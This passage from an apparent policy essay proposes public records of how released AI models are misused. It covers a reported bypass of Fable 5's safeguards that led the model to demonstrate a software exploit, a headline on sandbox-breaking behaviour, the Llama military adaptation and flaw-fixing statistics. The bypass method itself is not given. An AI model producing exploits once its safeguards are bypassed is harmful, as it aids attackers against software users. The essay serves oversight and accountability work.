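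An early entry in the new record would have been the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers found the bypass, and that the model identified several software flaws and demonstrated how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which Anthropic reports blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless work more often.

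Anthropic tested what people could have done without Fable 5. Several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration. If these results are right, the researchers' method gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic had a strong stake in this result, so whoever keeps the record should note who ran the test and check whether anyone else has repeated it.

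If some kind of attack had become rarer when the suspension began on 12 June and more common again in July, that would be very weak evidence that attackers had been using Fable 5. The model had been public for only three days, and attackers could have switched to another one.

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described misuse that the company had stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one case involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model, and in that case someone tried to copy the model's abilities. This is only mildly reassuring, because Fable 5 had been public for less than three months by the end of August and Anthropic reported only its most notable cases. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) notes that the company gave no broader figures on how much misuse it detects.

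A keeper might condense these events into four entries.

| Event in 2026 | Causal link | Without the model | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview, April | Conditional | Unknown | Ask what Anthropic found in its logs |
| Over 10,000 serious flaws found by defenders, by 22 May | Probable | Older models might have found many of them with the same budget | Look for a comparison at equal cost |
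| Bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, June | Certain that Fable 5 produced the material, but Anthropic describes no attack | Weaker models could do the same, according to Anthropic | Look for an independent test |
| One published case of copying, by August | Probable | Unknown | Check the next misuse report |

The keeper would also need to respond to new versions. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before. The keeper would have reason enough for an early review, because the drop could mean that the filter blocks fewer honest programmers or that it lets more attackers through.

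### Llama and the limits of open-weight records

Anthropic can at least search its own logs, but Meta had none when Reuters reported, on 1 November 2024, that Chinese researchers had adapted an early version of Meta's open-weight model Llama for military use. The researchers, some of whom worked at institutions under China's army, had described their tool, ChatBIT, in a paper published that June.

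| Field | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Artefact and snapshot | An early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters |
| Misuse foreseen at release | Meta's usage policy banned military uses. |
| Dated event | Paper published in June 2024, reported by Reuters on 1 November |
| Source | The researchers' own account, which Reuters reviewed |
| Causal link | Probable that they built ChatBIT on Llama. No known harm. |
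| Without the artefact | They could have used other open-weight models, including Chinese ones. |
| Protective uses | None found in connection with ChatBIT |
| Response | Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take back the weights. |
| Next review | Search in six months for new papers on ChatBIT and any sign that the army uses it |

An export-control officer would readily call this dual use. Under Kaffee and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on whether the researchers' purpose was malicious, and people in Beijing and Washington would probably disagree about that. Days after the Reuters story, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. Whoever keeps the record should therefore save the usage policy in force on the date of each event.

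The entry exists only because the researchers published a paper. If another army adapted Llama and didn't disclose it, its use would never appear in the record. Pratt and Tanjaya found little evidence of anyone tracking and sharing how people use open models. A closely monitored hosted model could easily have 50 entries while an open-weight model has one, and a reader comparing the totals might wrongly conclude that the open-weight model was safer.

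### Why counts mislead

Suppose another developer's chat app has 200 million users in its first year and 900 million in its second. Confirmed reports of fraud rise from 40 to 90, but the rate halves, from 0.2 to 0.1 per million users.

The lower rate could be misleading, however. If the developer cut its monitoring team after the first year, or fraudsters learned to avoid its filters, a smaller share of real cases would lead to a report.

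| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 40 | 90 |
| Users | 200 million | 900 million |
| Reports per million users | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Assumed share of cases that lead to a report | 50% | 20% |
| Estimated real cases | 80 | 450 |
| Estimated real cases per million users | 0.4 | 0.5 |

With these assumptions, the real rate rises by a quarter. If detection had improved instead, the real rate would have fallen by more than half.

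Nobody knows the true shares, but the keeper can ask the developer to run the old and new detection methods side by side for a month, as it should after changing a test. Komarla and Szymanski similarly let users compare test scores between versions only on criteria that have stayed the same.

The right figure also depends on the decision. A regulator needs the rate to tell whether the app has become riskier for each user, but police who have to investigate the cases need the total, which has risen more than fivefold in this example.

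Project Glasswing's figures have the same problem on the protective side. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical post by a security company, uses Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. On 2 November the ledger contained 37,966 findings, 217 of them marked as fixed.

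By that measure, software maintainers had fixed 0.6% of the findings, which VulnCheck calls a staggering failure. But Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public, and the fixes come to 3% of those. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, or 14%. Anthropic warned that it probably misses some fixes because maintainers don't always announce them. A record needs to define what each number includes, because supporters could cite the 129,000 flaws while critics cite the 0.6%.

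VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates in the ledger rose from two in September to about 1,650 in November. Some of these may be flaws that other people found independently. If so, they belong in the record as evidence of what defenders could do without the model.

### Who should keep the record

The developer of a hosted model has the logs and can respond quickly, but it decides which cases to publish. VulnCheck kept a separate list of entries attributable to Anthropic in the public catalogue of software flaws. The list had reached 442 entries, more than twice the number of fixes in Anthropic's ledger. Attackers were known to have exploited only two of these flaws, which is useful evidence about the feared wave of attacks. But an outsider could not examine the four-fifths of the ledger's findings that remained private.

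A repository such as Hugging Face could put a link to the record on the model's page, where people would see it before downloading. The repository can count downloads and derived models but has little information about how people use them. Journals and conferences could attach notes about later events to a paper, as journals already do with corrections. However, their editors have no special access to evidence of misuse, and many important models have no paper.

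A public body could combine evidence from several companies and keep the record going after a developer closes or a research team breaks up. It might also have the power to demand logs. But officials who had just restricted a model would have some interest in rating it as dangerous, and companies may share less with a body that can fine them.

It would probably be best for the developer to write the first version of each entry, and for an independent body to grade the serious ones and accept evidence from outsiders. The repository or journal would link to the result. For a dataset such as Sway, the university could take over when the project's funding ends, since the researchers may have moved to other jobs.

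The independent body needs money that the developer can't withdraw after an unwelcome grade. A fee on large developers, collected by a regulator, would meet this condition. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that organisations and governments fund research into the effects of released models, including independent research. For academic work, a funder could set aside a small part of the original grant. Searching for one day every six months for two years would take Sway's team four working days.

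### What stays confidential

The public version should leave out the same sensitive details as a developer's misuse report, but it can include the date and a general description. An independent body that has read the private version could confirm that the public version is fair, as STREAM proposes for test results.

Some details need to stay secret only for a while. Software companies conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after someone finds it, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner, so that people have time to update. A consequence record could use a similar delay. The keeper would add the entry immediately, with a note such as "details withheld until 1 March", so that readers would notice if the details didn't appear by then.

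Deleting data to protect privacy can also destroy evidence. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days and then deletes it in almost all cases. If a bank reported a scam after six weeks, the company might no longer be able to match the scam's text to a conversation. Keeping every conversation for years would be worse, because it would expose millions of innocent users to theft or surveillance. A reasonable compromise is to preserve only the conversations connected to an open case, which gives banks and police a reason to report quickly.

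### Blame, publicity and small teams

Developers may fear that a record will become a list of accusations. If the Sway team expects every scam that uses its data to be listed under its name, it may decide not to publish, or not to look for misuse. The keeper can reduce this fear by letting developers reply in the record and by keeping the causal grade separate from any judgement of fault. A grade of "certain" would mean that a fraudster used Sway, not that the team was careless. But a record can't and shouldn't be entirely free of blame. If a developer received three credible warnings and did nothing, the dates in the record would show this.

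Publicity could also help attackers, as with reports on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a severity scale for ways around safeguards, which could help the keeper of a record decide what to publish. Under the current proposal, severity depends on how much ability a method adds, how many tasks it works for, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily other people could find the method. Describing a method that is already all over the internet adds little risk, but the keeper should wait if only one researcher knows it.

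Waiting to publish is less useful for an open-weight model because the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded. In the worst cases, such as a model that gives reliable help with a biological weapon, the record's keeper should probably tell the authorities and publish almost nothing. Other developers might then repeat the mistake unless someone informs them privately.

The burden on small teams is a serious objection too. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model can't monitor patents, forums and news reports for years. Such a developer could wait for a credible report before starting a record, and include only the snapshot, event, source and response. Large developers, and small ones whose models become widely used, would keep the full record.

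Even a short record could become unmanageable if anyone can fill it with automated reports. Some volunteers who maintain open-source software asked Anthropic to slow its reports of flaws because they needed more time to write patches. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner by November and still had nine to assess. A repository could protect small developers by checking reports of misuse before passing them on and requiring each one to name the model and include some evidence that it was used.
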